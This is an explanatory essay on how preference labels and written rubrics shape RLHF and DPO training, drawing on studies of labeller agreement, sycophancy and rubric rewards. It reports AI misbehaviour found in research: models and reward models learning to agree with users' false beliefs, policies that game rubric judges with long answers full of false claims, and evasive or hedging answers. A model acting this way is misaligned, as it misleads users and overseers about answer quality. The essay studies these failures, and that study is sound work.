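| Accuracy | Do its statements match the post? | At least one substantial statement is wrong or unsupported |
| Coherence | Is it easy to understand on its own? | Errors or unclear wording make it somewhat difficult |
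| Overall quality | How well does it represent the post? | Acceptable, with room for significant improvement |

A summary with even one small unsupported statement could score at most 5 for accuracy. Labellers rated overall quality directly rather than averaging the other three scores. They could consider all three criteria and anything else they thought important, and weigh them as they liked.

The larger human-feedback policy scored higher than its supervised counterpart on every scale, with the biggest gain in coverage. It received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the summaries Reddit users had written. A count of wins would have shown that people preferred the new summaries, but not that the gain was mostly in coverage, where longer summaries have an advantage.

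The definition also depended on the material. For news articles, the researchers told labellers to care less about fluent sentences, because the human-written summaries used for comparison had started as bullet points. They also gave less weight to matching the purpose of the original. In a later project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI kept coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria but let labellers judge what was important.

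Agreement was much higher than in the 2019 study, although the figures are not directly comparable because labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. On the most difficult pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained policy, two researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. In cases they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have drawn attention to details that one person had missed or led people to adopt a colleague's standard.

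Stiennon and colleagues found that combining the votes of three labellers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. They also found that discarding labellers' less confident choices made the reward model worse.

These agreement rates show that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard fairly well, but not that readers of Reddit would agree with it. Stiennon and colleagues thought good summaries were fairly easy to define, but they warned against treating researchers' labels as the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what the model should do.

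### Ranking helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness

InstructGPT had to handle far more varied requests than summarisation models did, and Ouyang and colleagues changed their instructions to labellers as the project went on. They prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness in training, then reversed that order in the final evaluation.

The final instructions contain an exception to that ranking. Labellers should choose an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerns a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. For borderline cases, the instructions suggest asking which output the labeller would rather receive from a customer assistant. Two people could follow these rules carefully and still disagree about what counts as "much" or "slightly".

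The researchers also stopped asking labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how someone might use it. They asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

About 40 contractors produced the training data and most of the evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not gone through the screening test and had produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which suggests that the selection does not explain the first group's level of agreement.

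Specific instructions to labellers can affect the finished policy. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, but they did not train a second model with different labelling instructions to check.

An accident in the 2019 project gives more direct evidence that a single line in the instructions strongly influenced the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to pick the most positive continuation of a story but to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, and by the time they woke up, the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, however innocent the story's beginning.

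### What judges reward without being asked

Judges who receive little guidance apply their own standards. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors affect a single overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, including news summaries and product descriptions. Another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source text did.

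The researchers then varied the tone of the outputs by secretly instructing the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the writing was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and quality also had a correlation of 0.68. This could be partly because better answers sound more confident, but the errors that crowdworkers missed are clearer evidence that tone misled them.

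Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that answered a different prompt. The mismatch didn't make its facts any less true, but crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it. They had apparently formed a poor opinion of the whole answer and let it influence the individual scores. Similarly, labellers who rated Reddit summaries on four scales might have scored a summary's accuracy too generously because they liked it overall.

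Judges may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. The model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

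This analysis can't establish why people made their choices, so Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a message from a user who held the misconception and chose between two replies. One corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other agreed persuasively. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's misconception. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to judge an unfamiliar claim, but are little evidence of whether people enjoy flattery.

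The reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, made similar mistakes. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored a response that persuasively agreed with the misconception above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it scored the agreeing response higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so the reward model was not the only cause.

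*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Meta, separates justified agreement from flattery by using a model to judge the user's claims and how far each response endorsed them. The model matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set. Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

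| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, much of the preference for responses that agree with the user appears in cases where the user is right. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like being agreed with. But voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This is consistent with OpenAI's later trouble with thumbs-up votes on GPT-4o.

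The three datasets collected judgments from people in different roles. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers imagined they had written the request and chose the more helpful answer, while Chatbot Arena's voters were real users choosing the answer they liked. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who judges and what they are asked to do. The prompts and responses also differ between the datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

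Voters' unstated preferences may also explain why Tülu 2's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 after DPO on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, while its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.7. Training on HH-RLHF raised the safety score slightly, to 93.1. Ivison and colleagues suggested that Arena voters liked toxic answers, but did not test this. Voters may instead have disliked refusals, as Hosking's crowdworkers did, and so taught the policy to answer requests it should have declined. In either case, the voters had no particular reason to protect safety.

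### Choosing between images

A person choosing between two images may consider how well each matches the prompt, how attractive it is, and whether it has defects such as a hand with six fingers. The large image datasets differ in how many of these factors they record.

*Pick-a-Pic* (2023), by Kirstain and colleagues, introduced a dataset collected through a web application where users type a prompt, compare two generated images, and choose one or declare a tie. The first release contained over 500,000 examples. A later version has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on training fast image generators. The dataset records one overall preference for each pair, so a developer can't tell whether a user chose an image because it matched the prompt or because it was beautiful.

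Annotators for ImageReward, another dataset from 2023, gave more detail. They rated each image's match to the prompt and its fidelity, which includes freedom from defects, before ranking the images overall. HPSv2, from the same year, contains about 798,000 choices over 434,000 pairs of images, including some real images as well as generated ones. Its test prompts cover four styles: animation, concept art, painting and photography. A distorted face could be a defect in a photograph but deliberate in a painting, so one standard would be hard to apply to all four.

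These datasets offer limited evidence of how far people agree about images. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who writes the prompt also judges the images. That person knows what they wanted, which InstructGPT's labellers had to guess, but it means that each pair normally gets only one opinion. HPSv2 has fewer than two choices per pair on average, which is too few to show whether people are evenly divided on a particular pair or one person cast an unusual vote.

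Pick-a-Pic labels each choice with an anonymous user identifier, so researchers can study a person's taste across many pairs. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the histories of the 631 most active users to learn a separate reward for each, then tests them on 50 further pairs per user. Separate rewards can represent one user's taste for bright colours and another's for muted ones without treating either as a mistake.

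Smaller projects can give their judges clearer criteria. In *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues (2026) generated two images of each of 1,333 characters and set three requirements, in order of priority: the image had to be free of stray marks, the character had to be legible, and the writing had to capture the target style, such as the way ink bleeds or fades. The first author alone judged every pair and discarded those of equal quality.

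Kuwata and colleagues used a single annotator for consistency and to eliminate subjective bias. That person's taste still affects every label, and without a second annotator there is no agreement rate that might reveal it. After Diffusion-DPO, the characters were better formed overall, but the model failed to capture the distinctive features of brush writing. Style was the lowest-ranked requirement, which may have contributed to the failure, but brush writing was also highly variable, which could explain it instead.

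### Why judges disagree

Published agreement rates are hard to compare because they depend on the choices available. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, so random guessing would have produced 50% agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data with language models, people could declare a tie and still agreed almost 80% of the time on 300 samples. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined a dataset with a five-point preference scale, where two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items.

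Many disagreements concern whether there is any real difference at all. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who declared a tie and someone who chose a side. When two people both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. (Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

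If the instructions had forced a choice, judges who saw a tie would have had to pick almost at random. InstructGPT's developers encouraged ties and dropped them when training the reward model. This avoids near-random choices but discards the information that the two outputs were equally good.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes have no preference until a task requires one, especially on complex questions about values. In those cases, collecting more labels or training a separate reward model for each person would be a mistake, because there is no stable preference to learn. The paper therefore recommends distinguishing people with no preference from people with different preferences before deciding how to combine the labels.

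Unclear instructions are another source of disagreement that developers can reduce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that even trained annotators regularly met pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context. The reward models improved substantially with verified data and clear annotation protocols, but the developers changed several things together, so the benefit of the protocols alone is uncertain. The paper also questions whether a single reward model can represent such varied preferences.

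Judges can disagree about individual outputs and still rank models the same way. In *Whose Gold?*, crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about the same items but ranked six models in the same order. This agreement depended on the small number of models, since the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. RLHF and DPO train on the individual choices, which still contain the disagreement even when the ranking is stable.

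Learned judges match human ratings least well where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared people's ratings of open-ended responses with scores from reward models and model judges. Across all examples, the correlation with the average human rating was 0.33 for reward models and about 0.31 for model judges. On some subsets of the most disputed examples, it was close to zero for reward models and about 0.10 for model judges.

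In *TaP*, model judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. This makes their labels less noisy, but models trained on similar data may share the same biases. When a question divides people, labels from near-unanimous models must also leave out some people's views.

An agreement rate alone can't show whether people disagree because they make random mistakes or because they apply different standards. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This could happen if every comparison had one right answer and each person made a random mistake 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). It could also happen if nobody made mistakes and 16% of people consistently applied a different standard that reversed the choice.

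### When two standards become one reward

Two summaries can illustrate how RLHF and DPO handle disagreement between judges. Summary A is very accurate but leaves things out, while summary B covers more but contains errors. The judges agree on each summary's scores for accuracy and coverage and disagree only on how to weigh them.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 |
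|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Summary B | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Suppose 60% of judges weigh accuracy and coverage equally, and the other 40% give coverage three times the weight of accuracy. The first group always chooses summary A, and the second always chooses summary B. Over many judgements, A wins 60% of the time.

RLHF fits a reward model to these choices. If g is the gap between A's score and B's, the average loss is

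−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

This expression is smallest when σ(g) is 0.6, so g is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. DPO minimises the same expression with the difference between the two implicit rewards in place of g, so the best fit for that difference is also 0.405.

The ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A over B by exp(g/β). With β at 0.1, this factor is exp(4.05), or about 58. If the reference model was equally likely to write either summary, the trained policy would write A about 98% of the time when it wrote one of the two, and the 40% of judges who prefer B would almost never get the summary they want. With β at 1, the factor would be only 1.5, and the policy would write A 60% of the time. The choice of β therefore partly determines how often the policy writes the summary the minority prefers, although developers usually set β for other reasons.

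Now suppose that every judge weighs accuracy and coverage equally, so A is the right choice for all of them, but they carelessly pick B 40% of the time. The loss is the same as in the first case because it includes the proportion of judges who chose A, but not who they were or why they chose it. Both methods again find a gap of 0.405 and produce the same policy. Strongly favouring A is sensible here because it corrects the judges' mistakes, whereas in the first case it overrules people who made none. More labels of the same kind would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

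In practice, most pairs have only one label, so the split between judges would be spread over many similar pairs and be even harder to see. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites evidence that combining labels in this way rewards a model as much for a decisive choice when people were closely divided as when they largely agreed.

Developers can tell the two situations apart if they collect more information. Two different judges would agree 52% of the time in either case (0.6² + 0.4²). But a judge who compared the same pair twice would give the same answer every time if the cause was a difference in standards, and only 52% of the time if it was random carelessness. Recording which judge made each comparison, as Pick-a-Pic does, would also show whether the people who chose B consistently favoured coverage on other pairs. Ziegler and colleagues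 suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary instead of ranking it. Two people may agree that both flaws are real even if they disagree about which is worse.

Even if developers had a complete record of every judge's standards, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Counting votes favours A by 60 to 40. Averaging the judges' weights gives 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for coverage, and both summaries then score 5.2. The minority's stronger preference, 0.75 points against the majority's 0.5, offsets its smaller size. RLHF and DPO use only the choices, so both favour A, even if the developers would have considered the two summaries equally good.

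## Experiments with written criteria in both methods

There is a good case against writing criteria down. If judges know more than they can put into words, any list of criteria will leave something out, and training won't protect whatever is missing. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate or define it, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a simple reward for either task, but a robot could often score well without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using 900 comparisons and no definition of a good backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a double backflip learned from 300 comparisons. A reward that scored each moment separately failed to teach it, because the number of rotations depends on what has already happened.

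The same experiments also show the limits of this argument. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, so they already knew what they were looking for. For other tasks, they hired contractors and gave them written priorities and tiebreakers. With the hopping robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and the height of its centre decided close cases. With a robot called Ant, contractors had to put standing upright first. Their choices trained it better than choices computed from the task's official reward, apparently because of that instruction. It was also possible to write a reward for backflips. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) uses one as a baseline and credits it to Christiano and colleagues. That reward increases with the number of backflips in a given time.

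Comparisons also leave out anything the judge can't see. The official rewards for these robots penalised large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because torques don't show in a video clip. A developer who cared about wear on a real robot's joints would have had to write that criterion down.

### Where criteria enter each method

A rubric usually becomes a number in the same way under both methods. Each item has a weight, and a judge decides whether the output satisfies it:

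score = (total weight of the satisfied items) / (total weight of all items)

For the Reddit post about the beach date, a rubric might give 3 points for saying it is the man's first date, 3 for saying he wants tips, 2 for mentioning his nerves and 1 for mentioning how recently he met the girl. Summary A satisfies everything except the last item and scores 8/9, or 0.89. Summary B satisfies only the second and last items and scores 4/9, or 0.44.

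In reinforcement learning, this score is the reward, either replacing the reward model's score or added to it. If GRPO compared just these two summaries, their average score would be 0.67 and their advantages 0.22 and −0.22. In DPO, the scores only determine that A is chosen and B is rejected, so the loss would be the same if they had scored 0.89 and 0.88. Developers can still use the size of the gap to decide which pairs to keep.

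Criteria can also enter earlier, as instructions to whoever compares the outputs. Either method can then train on the resulting choices without modification.

### Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used criteria at this earlier stage to train an Anthropic assistant to be harmless, replacing human labels for harm with about ten written principles. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to principles drawn at random, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and a model picked the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human choices about helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. DPO did not exist yet, but it could have been used to train a policy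 on the same pairs.

Bai and colleagues argue that tens of thousands of human choices reveal little about what a developer is training for, even when published, because nobody can summarise so much information. They also argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if they leave them unstated.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. Part of this advantage may come from the test, which used a different standard from the one the older assistants had learned. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, but those in the new test had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

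Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) later tried replacing a specific list of principles with a single broad one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* that both kinds are useful.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu et al., 2024) used something closer to a marking scheme. It split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer and set rules for ranking the combinations. In a simplified example for a request the model should refuse, a short apology and a statement that it can't help score 7. Each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by one, and disallowed content reduces it to 1. A language model checks the statements, and the researchers fit a safety reward to the rankings. They add this to the score from a reward model trained only for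 helpfulness and use the total as the reward in PPO, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

The simplest way to make criteria more explicit is to ask for several scores instead of one. In the UltraFeedback comparison by Ivison and colleagues, DPO did slightly better, by 0.7 points on average, with pairs chosen by the average of separate scores than with pairs chosen by one overall score. Reasoning improved by 2.1 points, and truthfulness and instruction following by 1.7 each, while factual knowledge, coding and safety each fell by between 0.2 and 0.6. Such mixed results are weak evidence that separate scores help.

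HelpSteer's separate scores may also help explain how it matched the much larger HH-RLHF, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to tell. Using several scores to choose between responses also requires deciding how to combine them. For HelpSteer, Ivison and colleagues averaged every score except verbosity, so length itself did not affect the choice.

Ivison and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the labels matter more than which models generated the outputs. They ran DPO on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, generated by strong, middling and weak models. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so outputs from stronger models did not produce a better policy.

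### Checklists for building DPO pairs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave each request its own checklist instead of applying the same fixed set of qualities to a poem and a tax question. The requests were 130,000 taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small Qwen2.5 models wrote answers of varying quality to each request, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model listed the ways in which an answer could fail. The larger model phrased each possible failure as a yes-or-no question and gave it a weight from 0 to 100.

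The policy, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, wrote two answers to each request, and the 72-billion-parameter model rated both on every item, also from 0 to 100. Because single ratings were noisy, the researchers averaged 25 ratings for each item. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the answer contains a required word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's rating. They kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item, then trained the policy with DPO, using the higher-scoring answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

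For comparison, they also selected DPO pairs with two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. They tested two further versions with the same 72-billion-parameter judge, which rated each answer on four fixed qualities in one version and as a whole in the other.

| What picked the chosen output | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
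| Skywork reward model | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge with four fixed qualities | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge with no criteria | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

(The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length. The 72.6 on FollowBench is doubtful, because three of the five published scores behind it are identical to those of the judge with no criteria.)

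The last two rows are the most informative because the judge and its instructions were nearly the same in both. Adding checklists improved every score, by 3.6 to 8.0 points. The checking programs don't account for all of the improvement, since the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them, compared with 70.3 for the judge with no criteria.

The paper's title overstates its results. Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, the two tests of general conversation. The other three benchmarks measure how many stated requirements an answer meets, which is close to what a checklist rewards. Even on IFEval, the gain almost disappears under stricter marking, where the score rose only from 72.5 to 72.6.

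How the model wrote the checklists also affected the results. When it wrote them from the request alone, without sample answers, the resulting policy scored 74.3 on IFEval, below the starting model, and 72.8 on FollowBench. Sample answers give the model examples of failures it might not identify from the request alone. This fits part of Christiano and colleagues' argument, since flaws are easier to recognise than to list in advance.

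Rating the answers against the checklists took 92 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about three hours for DPO. Using five ratings per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Rubrics as the reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the rubric score directly in reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 items per question. One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric has items for using the right formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and explaining why a doctor would correct the acidosis only partially at first.

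The policy, Qwen2.5 7B, generated 16 answers to each question and learned from their scores through GRPO. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In one version, it marked each rubric item and a formula added up the weights. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. A fixed list of generic items, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

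The researchers also trained on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 questions they had held back.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
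| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rating against a reference answer alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%, as did using a rubric written without one. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference here is only 0.3 points. The best result came from using a reference answer to write the rubric, so expert knowledge still mattered.

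HealthBench also favours this method, because it scores answers with rubrics and because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, was a more independent test of the scientific policy. The relative gain over plain ratings there was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Gunjal and colleagues did not test DPO, and Viswanathan and colleagues did not test online reinforcement learning. The two studies also used different policies, tasks and judges, so their results can't show which method makes better use of written criteria. A fair test would give both methods the same rubrics and include DPO on fresh outputs.

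### Criteria for open-ended writing

By 2026, developers were using rubric rewards for many tasks without checkable answers and were also combining them with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

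Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, applied written criteria to a therapeutic exercise in which a person learns to explain a bad event less harshly. "This failure proves I'm worthless" might become "This was a tough situation, not a reflection of my abilities". Many different rewrites could be good, so word overlap with a reference answer would be a poor measure of quality. The researchers instead had a language model score each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: how far the explanation had shifted, whether it exaggerated the event, whether it was coherent, and whether it encouraged constructive coping. The best and worst of several rewrites became a DPO pair. The policy improved on these scores, which it had been trained to raise, but reviews by experts and other model judges also supported the result.

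Criteria can also define what a bad output looks like. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (Wang and Ge, 2026) trained a model to write hotels' replies to customer reviews. The data contained only one human reply per review, so there was nothing to compare it with. The researchers had GPT-4 write worse replies based on theories of what customers consider fair treatment after a complaint, and used those replies as the rejected outputs. Human judges preferred the final policy's replies 71.8% of the time. But Wang and Ge also added missing facts to the training data, ordered the pairs from easy to hard, and loosened DPO's constraint, so the criteria may explain only part of this result.

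A developer could repeat Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback comparison for images, using ImageReward. The developer would train one generator on pairs picked by the average of ImageReward's ratings for fidelity and match to the prompt, and another on pairs picked by its overall rankings. People who had seen neither set of labels would then compare the two generators' images.

### Satisfying the items without improving the answer

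A rubric score is still a proxy for quality, so training can over-optimise it, just as it can over-optimise a reward model's score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

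Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items for which the policy had newly earned credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Judge during training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
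| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were not real. The judges credited answers that met only part of an item, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted loosely related content. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might credit an answer that gives the right dose but not the four-hour period. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions.

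A better judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

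Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to items that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to items about correctness or things to avoid. Listing facts that a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way in which it could mislead or ramble. The policy learned to write much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

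The evidence for this explanation is a correlation from single training runs, and all the judges were models. But model judges tend to favour longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the starting model's shorter answers.

DPO has a similar problem. In Viswanathan and colleagues' first experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone.

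### Who sets the weights

In Viswanathan and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the items and chose their weights. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. Removing these labels did not lower the policy's score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

Weights matter more when the items conflict. A medical answer can include both the formula and the dose, but a short summary may have to leave out one fact to include another. In the earlier example of two groups of judges, a different weight on coverage was enough to reverse the choice between two summaries.

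Adding up weighted scores also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another, as Tülu 3's averaged ratings did. Few readers would accept a thorough but false summary, so accuracy is better treated as a requirement for every summary.

Writing the weights down doesn't settle who should choose them. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research and that a wider group of stakeholders should revise them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses Anthropic's constitution under the heading of "private" constitutional AI. A written list at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. With a large set of unexplained choices, they would first have to work out what the judges had rewarded.

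### Repairing and recovering criteria

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric before training begins, as in *RubricArmor* (2026). *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising items and reweighting groups of items during training in response to the policy's errors, while preserving the rubric's original requirements. This could catch problems that appear only once the policy has changed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simpler method, leaving out a random subset of rubric items at each training step so that the rubric varies during training. This makes any one item harder to exploit, but it doesn't add missing items, so a rubric that has no penalty for false statements will still have none.

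Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign of a weak judge that takes little compute to measure. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training judge's scores showed no such sign. But the test measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it would not reveal an incomplete rubric.

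None of these repairs fully answers the argument for tacit comparison, because a judge may still notice something that nobody has written down. One response is to derive the criteria from comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work that compares pairs of outputs during training and uses the differences to develop the rubric. Developers could do something similar with human choices they have already collected. In the earlier analysis of Anthropic's helpfulness data, for example, 23 named features predicted people's choices about as accurately as a large reward model.

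A list recovered in this way describes what judges rewarded, which may not be what developers want. The list from the Anthropic data included agreement with the user's beliefs. Someone would still have to decide which criteria to keep.

Checking the result also requires judges who don't depend on the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* recommends regular tests with a stronger judge from a different model family, on prompts unlike those in training, but cautions that even this judge is not ground truth. If it uses the same rubric, it can also miss problems the rubric leaves out. People who have never seen the rubric can still notice that an answer is tedious or beside the point.

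### A specification for a good summary

A specification for the Reddit posts could begin by stating its purpose, which is that someone who has not read the post should learn the writer's situation and what the writer wants. It might then list two conditions and four scored items.

| Criterion | How to judge it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The post supports every statement | Required |
| Length | No more than 40 words | Required |
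| Request | States what the writer is asking for | 3 |
| Situation | Gives the facts a reader would need in order to reply (half marks for some of them) | 3 |
| Clarity | Makes sense to someone who has not read the post | 2 |
| Economy | Contains no detail that such a reader could do without | 2 |

A summary that fails either condition scores zero. People could reasonably dispute the limit and the points, so the specification should record who chose them and why.

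Suppose summaries A and B both meet the conditions and earn full marks for request, clarity and economy. A includes the facts that this is the man's first date and that he is nervous, so it also gets full marks for the situation and scores 10. B leaves out both facts, so it gets half marks for the situation and scores 8.5. A third summary includes every important fact but scores zero because it calls the girl his girlfriend, which the post does not support.

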